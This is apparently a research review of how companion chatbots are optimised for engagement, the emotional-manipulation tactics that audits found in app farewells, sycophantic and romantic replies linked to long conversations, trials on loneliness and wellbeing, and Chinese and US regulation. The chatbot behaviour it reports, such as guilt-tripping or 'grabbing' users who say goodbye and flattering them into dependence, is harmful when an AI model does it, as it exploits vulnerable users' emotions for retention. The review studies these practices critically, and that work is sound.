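Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014, combined emotion recognition with an engagement target. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, its developers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report that they measured success by the number of active users and the number of conversation turns per session, averaged over one to six months of use. That average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23, compared with 9 for conversations between people in the team's own study.

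XiaoIce used classifiers to label each message's topic and the user's intent, opinion and emotion (one of five), and to track how the emotion changed during the conversation. It combined these labels with a profile of the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality to find and rank possible replies.

The ranking program was trained on replies that people had graded from 0 to 2. A reply got 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive it forward. Because the scale rewarded empathy only in combination with continuation, it had no grade for a kind reply that rightly ends a conversation, such as telling someone to ring their sister.

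Another component of XiaoIce changed the subject when the user seemed bored, based on replies such as "OK" or "go on". In a month-long test, it added half a turn to the average session. In the paper's example, a user says "Ah! Boring" and later says he is going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song, and the conversation continues.

When a user expressed strongly negative sentiment, the chatbot could start a comforting routine, which ran in more than 50 million sessions. Zhou and colleagues list the routine among the chatbot's "deep engagement" skills and do not report whether users felt better afterwards.

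Whether reading emotions made people talk longer is less clear. When the team tested the full emotion module on users of the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly. The number of active users there grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but the paper gives no growth figure for a comparison group without the module. The average session had already reached 23 turns in 2016, two years before the module's release.

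XiaoIce's designers knew that their target could do harm. They chose a long-run average because a chatbot can prolong a single session by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?", which makes people less likely to return. They also worried that users might become addicted to a personality more perfect than any human's. After seeing conversations as long as 29 hours, they limited each session to 30 minutes, and they wanted XiaoIce to suggest sleep to anyone who started a long conversation at two in the morning.

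### Chai's rewards for staying and returning

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used engagement as a training signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) considered human ratings slow and expensive, so they took labels from users' behaviour. Their simplest scheme labelled a reply good if the user kept chatting after it and bad otherwise. They trained a reward model to predict this label from the recent conversation. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

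The team also tried a second label, whether the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. In a 30-day experiment, separate groups of new users got a chatbot steered by one label, by both, or by neither. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model, with retention measured at day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
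| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, 12.1%. Avoiding replies that people disliked barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between those two gains is probably real but not certain, and the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with placeholders where some results should be.

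Chai's reward model had no emotion labels, but it could still have learned emotional cues. Its input included users' messages, so any sign of loneliness or infatuation that predicted another message would have made it more accurate. Nobody checked whether it learned such cues. Irvine and colleagues define success as engagement and entertainment and did not measure mood or loneliness, so their experiment cannot show whether the users who came back on day 30 were better off.

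XiaoIce's 2018 design and Chai's 2023 experiment don't show which behavior companies reward in training today. Large developers now say little about the signals they train on, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from how chatbots behave. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is an exception, published after a public failure.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the company can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the conversations with the most messages.

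The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and said goodbye. The team collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Excluding Flourish, the average was 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43% and calls the farewells real, but the results section supports the lower figure and the users were simulated.

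The team measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results.

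| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go ("*Grabs you by the arm*") | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding a response | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
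| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative answers, and the experiments did not test it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used two tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral answer. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so high because people who got the neutral answer sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

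The hook kept people talking by making them curious, and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The team read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one promised to be back after eight that evening.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much these messages delay people who want to leave. The software prompted participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and even a reply of "bye" counted as engagement. The ratings of the fictional app have a different weakness, because the raters read only one exchange and had no attachment to the app. A user with a two-year relationship might forgive a clingy message, or like it.

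The audit also does not show that anyone designed the tactics to keep users. Several apps offer fictional characters, and a possessive boyfriend may beg a user to stay because that is what possessive boyfriends do in stories. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. Of the six companies, only Chai has a published record of training for longer conversations, and its app had the lowest rate of the five that used such tactics. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can stop the behaviour whatever its origin.

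### Which messages came before long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the logs were obtained through a support group. They contain 391,562 messages, and where the model is known, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features that a message might have, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. Its labels agreed moderately with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.57).

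For each feature, the team then estimated how many messages remained in the conversation after a message with it, compared with messages without it. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest seems to have been more than 50% longer, although the paper's wording of this result is inconsistent. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot exaggerated its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

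These results do not show that the messages made people stay. The analysis compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 left to run, and one halfway through a 50-message conversation has 25, so the comparison mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic messages could lengthen a conversation or could become more likely once it has gone on for hours.

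The user's own feelings could also explain both the longer conversations and the chatbot's romantic replies, because someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will talk to it for longer and prompt such replies. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot may have been responding to the user's interest, and its replies may then have deepened the user's attachment.

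A chatbot can learn to return affection from novels, or from raters who like warm answers, so even if romantic replies prolong conversations, that would not prove a company had trained it for longer ones. Evidence of design would have to come from inside the company, such as the reward signals or tests in which managers kept a version because sessions grew longer. An experiment could determine whether claims of love or sentience prolong conversations by randomly preventing some chatbots from making them and comparing how long people stay.

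The sample is also small, and all 19 people in it had come to harm, so the logs cannot show how often affectionate conversations end well. Even so, a safeguard might matter most when applied to the chatbot's own messages, because a classifier can check them for the features associated with the longest conversations without estimating the user's mood.

### Usage targets, advertising and subscriptions

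According to the New York Times investigation that reconstructed the GPT-4o update, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The investigation also reported that OpenAI aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often deny optimising for time spent, and cite OpenAI's August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI says there that it cares less about time or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Both someone who asks one question a day and someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening because they have stopped seeing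 friends count as daily users. A company can therefore keep a promise not to optimise for time spent and still gain from emotional reliance.

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to want long or frequent conversations, which create room for more advertisements. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test showing advertisements to adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan. It said the advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, and repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

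To apply such an exclusion, a system has to detect which conversations are about mental health. The man's remark about the insurance would qualify if the system understood it. The system might treat his anger at his manager as a question about work, and it is hard to say how it would classify his nightly visits. Keeping advertisements out of emotional conversations also doesn't remove the incentive to encourage those conversations. If comfort brings him back every evening, he may also ask about running shoes, and an advertisement can appear beside that answer.

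Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to maximise time spent with Claude and return visits, even though the most useful conversation may be short. The company earns money from subscriptions and business customers, so the position also suits it commercially.

A company that charges a fixed subscription price has little reason to prolong a session, because an extra hour of conversation brings in no more money and adds to its computing bill. But it still needs the customer to renew next month, and attachment to a companion is a strong reason to renew. Companion apps often combine several sources of income. When De Freitas and colleagues did their audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium add-ons.

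### Whether retention rewards helping people

Companies' best reply to these concerns is that manipulation is bad for business because a user who feels worse after every session will eventually leave. On this view, a company that looks far enough ahead should want to help people. Chai's experiment gives this argument some support, because the target that lengthened conversations most was the weakest at bringing people back. The ratings of the fictional app also give it some support, because the neediest and most coercive answers made people much more eager to leave.

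The two-selves model is another reason to prefer return visits to session length as a metric. The thoughtful self decides whether to start a session, but the impulsive self can prolong it, so a return visit is better evidence that the user expects to benefit.

But that evidence shows only that the expected benefit is above zero. In the table of invented values, the user kept using the very moreish version despite gaining almost nothing from it, and its sessions were longer than those of the version that helped most. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The need to retain users stops a company from making them much worse off than they would be without the product, as long as users can judge this correctly, but it gives the company no reason to do better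 than that.

Users also turn against an app only when they recognise the tactic it is using. The offer of one more thing delayed departure by far the most, and people who read it were no more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all five tactics and kept whichever raised engagement without raising complaints would choose that one.

The argument is weakest for people with little else in their lives. In the model, the user compares the app with W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. With W at 1 and the other values as before, the user tolerates sessions of up to 7.5 items before quitting. If W falls to 0.5 because the user has lost touch with friends and has nothing to do in the evenings, the limit rises to 15. The man who no longer returns his friends' calls would be among the last to leave a product that was doing him little good,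 and his continued use would count in the product's favour even if it had helped to isolate him.

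## What trials and usage data show about chatbot use and wellbeing

The chatbot may have drawn the man in the earlier example away from his friends, or he may have turned to it because he was already withdrawing. Depression could also have caused both his withdrawal and his chatbot use. Any of these would make heavy users lonelier on average, so we cannot tell from a survey that finds them lonelier whether chatbots are the cause.

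Researchers often measure loneliness twice and adjust for the first score, but this removes only part of the problem. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, that nobody's true loneliness changes, and that lonelier people use chatbots more. Let r be the correlation between use and true loneliness, and ρ the questionnaire's reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. After the adjustment, use still predicts the second score with a standardised coefficient of

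r√ρ(1 − ρ) / (1 − r²ρ)

If r is 0.3 and ρ is 0.85, the coefficient is 0.045. Someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would seem to have become 0.045 standard deviations lonelier, only because the first questionnaire measured loneliness imperfectly. Some effects in long-term surveys are no larger than this.

Random assignment makes lonely people equally likely to end up in each group, so their existing loneliness doesn't bias the comparison. But this applies only to what the researchers assign. If they assign a chatbot's voice or a conversation topic and let people talk for as long as they like, any result about time spent is still only a correlation.

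### The OpenAI and MIT studies

The joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that produced the EmoClassifiers combined usage data, a survey and a trial. Phang and colleagues followed people who had been among ChatGPT's 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and compared their usage data with that of a random sample of the mode's users. The heavy users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

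Emotional use was concentrated in a small group even among the heavy users. For most cues, most of the roughly 6,000 people in the detailed analysis triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. It fired regularly only for the top tenth, and for a few people it fired in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at averages would barely notice this group.

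The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of each group held these views. The survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so it may have missed many of the voice users it was meant to cover. It mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT and did not include a standard wellbeing questionnaire.

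In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine combinations. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

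| Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| On average, people ended the month less lonely but socialising less | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |
| Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time | Random assignment, weakened by the adjustment for time |
| Personal topics went with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended use, for the same time spent | Random assignment, weakened by the adjustment for time |
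| People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent | Correlation |

The paper's revised abstract reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned. The earlier analysis may have favoured voice because it adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, so the assigned version may have affected how long people talked. Someone who spends half an hour a day with a plain text chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends half an hour with an engaging voice. Comparing the two would make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect.

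The trial found no significant effects, but some versions may still have been better than others. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than the people in the usage data.

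The two parts of the project also show that comparing people who chose different products can be misleading. In an early sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, the classifiers for the chatbot's own messages flagged text conversations most often. Much of the emotional character of voice chats on the platform may therefore come from who chooses voice and what they use it for.

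### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They found a direction v in the activations of a Llama model that corresponds to humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. Adding a multiple λ of it to the activations h,

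h′ = h + λv

made the chatbot friendlier when λ was positive and more formal when it was negative. They used five versions, with λ from −1 to +1.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned each person to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

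| Outcome | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, fastest with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, fastest with relationship-seeking versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
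| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Measured before and after |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | Measured before and after |

People came to enjoy the friendly versions less but became sadder to leave them. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something is ending. The friendly versions also put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

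The wellbeing result is more informative than most null results because it is precise. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. Friendliness increased attachment but had no measurable effect on wellbeing on average. A company that tested the versions on new users would have picked a friendly one, and its advantage would have mostly disappeared by the twentieth session.

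Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of about 0.5. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to 0.28, and that models had been getting friendlier each year.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weak evidence on its own, since random changes in the two ratings would produce the same pattern in about a quarter of people. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the topics were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people.

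Talking to a chatbot about emotional subjects for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking to it about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had caused harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. The group that discussed emotional subjects had about the same emotional health as these people, while the group that discussed politics had better emotional health. This suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed people, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

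### Relief after a conversation and loneliness two weeks later

Some of the best evidence in favour of companion chatbots comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who also audited manipulative goodbyes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), they measured people's loneliness before and after conversations with a companion chatbot. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and daily use over a week also reduced it. They then compared a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. Feeling heard was an important part of why loneliness fell, so a chatbot that responds to emotion can help lonely people feel better.

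A longer trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had a less encouraging result. In the trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

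Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling. The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot eases loneliness briefly but doesn't reduce it over the long term. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC study, suspects that the chatbot helped less than a person because it gave students no chance to support someone in return. The students who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended, so the option that helped more in this study was also more engaging.

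The participants in the UBC trial were first-year students, who are surrounded by people they could meet. The researchers note that a chatbot might do more for a housebound person with nobody to text, but the trial can't show whether it would.

### What happens when people stop

Most trials give people a chatbot, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who stopped using them. Between May and July 2026, the researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

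People who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the study, when people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

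Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. If these small exchanges with other people explain the result, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without detecting or exploiting any emotion, and monitoring for emotional reliance would not reveal the effect.

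The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 7.7% of written answers mentioned turning to people for help they would have sought from AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although a statistical correction for this gave similar results. The team recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so those most attached to a chatbot probably never took part.

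People who used AI for longer each day benefited no more from stopping than lighter users did, but people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more than those with newer ones.

No trial here followed people for a year, but two surveys did. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were using the chatbots more intensively by then, or confiding in them more, spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The estimated indirect effect on wellbeing through time with people was small, about −0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't rule out that unhappy people withdrew from others first and then turned to the chatbots.

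In the other survey, more than 2,000 people answered questions every three months. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, with effects of similar size. Dunigan Folk, a co-author, told 404 Media that this was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both.

How agreeable a chatbot is may also matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic version made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. That could start the kind of withdrawal seen in the surveys, but three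 weeks is too short to tell.

### Whether responding to emotion helps

These trials mostly compare chatbots with different personalities, or a chatbot with no chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional responsiveness more directly, using three GPT-4o versions of a WhatsApp coach that encourages physical activity. One was instructed not to show empathy, another used the model's ordinary empathy, and the third looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and answered them as a health professional might. Thirteen people used all three over six weeks.

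Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet with the more empathetic versions, their step counts rose more on average and their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster. If this holds up, users can underrate emotional responsiveness as well as overrate flattery.

Thirteen people are too few to compare the versions with confidence. A review the team cites found that older coaching chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day. If a person's daily average varied between periods with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps (an invented figure), the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 780 steps, which is more than the entire expected benefit of having a coach. The effects of one version could also persist after a person switches to the next.

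Feeling understood may not require accurate detection. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion that estimated their emotions and chose a coping strategy to match. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, how well people felt understood was largely unrelated to how closely the estimates matched their own ratings. They felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings. They also reported more pleasant feelings after guided conversations, but the study had no comparison group, so some of that improvement might have come from time passing or from writing about the problem.

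### People with clinical symptoms

The clearest benefits come from chatbots built for treatment. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of programs that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. Across ten trials with 1,301 participants, depression scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower with the chatbot, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Results varied considerably between trials, and the effect on anxiety, measured across eight trials, was close to zero.

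One of the few trials of a generative chatbot in people with significant symptoms tested Therabot, whose developers trained it on dialogues modelled on therapy. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, 106 of whom received access to the chatbot. The researchers prompted this group to use it daily for four weeks, then let them choose whether to use it for another four. Their symptoms improved more than those of the group without access. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial can't separate the effects of the therapy from those of daily attention. The result also does not extend to companions or general chatbots, which have different aims and training.

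It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Quan and colleagues cite a review of 32 trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the long-term estimate is based on little data. Adding a language model does not always help either. *When LLMs Can’t Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial with 81 people in which adding language-model features to a nutrition chatbot did not consistently improve users' diet, emotional wellbeing or engagement.

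The absence of teenagers is a larger gap. The trials of general chatbots and companions described here recruited adults or university students, although teenagers are among the users regulators and parents worry about most.

### Where use and wellbeing diverge

| Outcome | With more chatbot use, or a friendlier chatbot | Source | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness just after a session | Better | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Yes |
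| Negative mood just after a session | Better than after journaling | UBC | Yes |
| Depression, with a therapy chatbot | Better | *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | Yes |
| Loneliness after two weeks | No better than journaling | UBC | Yes |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | Unchanged | Kirk and colleagues | Yes |
| Mood and general wellbeing over two weeks | Unchanged | Zhao and colleagues | Yes |
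| Loneliness over two weeks | Slightly worse | Zhao and colleagues | Yes |
| Dependence and socialising over four weeks | Worse among the heaviest users | Fang and colleagues | No |
| General wellbeing over a year | Slightly worse | Zhang and colleagues | No |

The improvements appear right after a conversation or during treatment. The harms mostly concern contact with other people and are largest among those who chose to use chatbots heavily. In that group, it is also hardest to rule out that people who were already worse off chose to use chatbots more.

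Averages can also hide serious harm to a few users. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, average wellbeing would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. Even the precise trial by Kirk and colleagues could not have detected a drop that small.

The questionnaires also have limitations. The UCLA loneliness scale measures feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. A chatbot's company could improve someone's score even as they see fewer people, which is why participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial could end the month both less lonely and less sociable. The Lubben scale measures contact with family and friends and the help they offer, so it can detect a shrinking social circle but can miss loneliness in someone with many friends.

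Scales for dependence and problematic use make sense only for people who use a chatbot. Phang and colleagues therefore first measured both after a week of use, which was too late to capture any immediate effect. For the same reason, a group without a chatbot could not have provided a comparison on these scales.

A trial that measures wellbeing with a questionnaire such as the WHO-5 could record the early days of a manic episode as an improvement. Someone whose chatbot has convinced them that they have made a world-changing discovery may report high energy and excellent spirits, and these questionnaires do not test whether a person's beliefs are true.

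## Laws that require detection or restrict engagement techniques

China and several American states have adopted rules for companion chatbots without waiting for longer trials, and the European Union's AI Act addresses some of the same issues. The laws differ in whether they require providers to look for distress or dependence in users, and in which engagement techniques they prohibit. An adult like the man in the earlier example would have quite different protection in Beijing, Seattle and Berlin.

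### China's Interim Measures

China goes furthest in both requiring detection and restricting engagement techniques. Its internet regulator and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and the Measures took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

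The regulator had published a draft in December 2025. The final text is less intrusive in some ways and stricter in others.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emotions | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service | Identify safety risks that users face |
| Clear signs of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
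| Who must name a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Free exit | Emotional companionship services only | All covered services |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
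| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The rules no longer include a general duty to assess emotions, but Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* both describe them as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. The text supports this description only indirectly, because most of the duties begin when a provider discovers a problem. A provider that discovers extreme mood swings must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If it discovers excessive dependence, it must show a pop-up saying that the user is talking to AI. A provider that never looked for these signs could claim that it never discovered them.

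Other articles make this a poor defence. Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence. They must also submit a safety assessment at launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how they identify users in extreme states. A large provider therefore needs some kind of crisis detector, though it no longer has to score every user's mood.

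The final text drops the human takeover, which *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls logistically complicated. It also cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. But a person who took over would also have noticed many false alarms. The final text requires the provider to contact a relative or friend promptly and does not explicitly require anyone to check the classifier's result first. The danger does have to be clear, so the man's remark about the insurance would probably not qualify on its own.

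The Measures also restrict how a service keeps users engaged, and most of these rules protect adults as well as children. A provider may not pander to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships, which comes close to a ban on harmful sycophancy. It may not manipulate users psychologically into unreasonable decisions. It also may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

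How widely these rules apply depends on what counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes the technical standards. A dialogue would count if it met two of three criteria: the system has emotion recognition switched on, the result affects its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. This could encourage providers to detect less, because a warm companion with no emotion recognition would meet only the third criterion and escape the rules, while the same companion with a distress detector would be covered. The test also assumes that emotion recognition is a component someone can switch off, but the probe studies suggest it may be part of how a language model processes any message.

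### State laws in the United States

The table compares three state laws, based on their texts. California passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), and Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026 with *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) and *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026).

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
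|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm (all users) | Refer users who express them to crisis services; use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts | Detect them by evidence-based methods, refer users to the 988 line, and intervene further if they continue | Identify them by reasonable methods, including eating disorders, and refer users to crisis services |
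| Engagement techniques | No ban | Bans for minors only | Bans for minors only |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are minors | Also users it has reason to believe are minors | Known minors, and all users of chatbots directed to minors |
| Reminders for minors | Take a break, every three hours | Take a break, every three hours | The chatbot is not human, every hour |
| Lawsuits by users | At least $1,000 per violation | At least $1,000 per violation | Under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with no fixed sum |

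All three therefore require some detection, since an operator must recognise a suicidal message before it can refer the user to a hotline. They require much less than China does, because the duty depends on what the user expresses, and no state requires an operator to estimate dependence, loneliness or mood.

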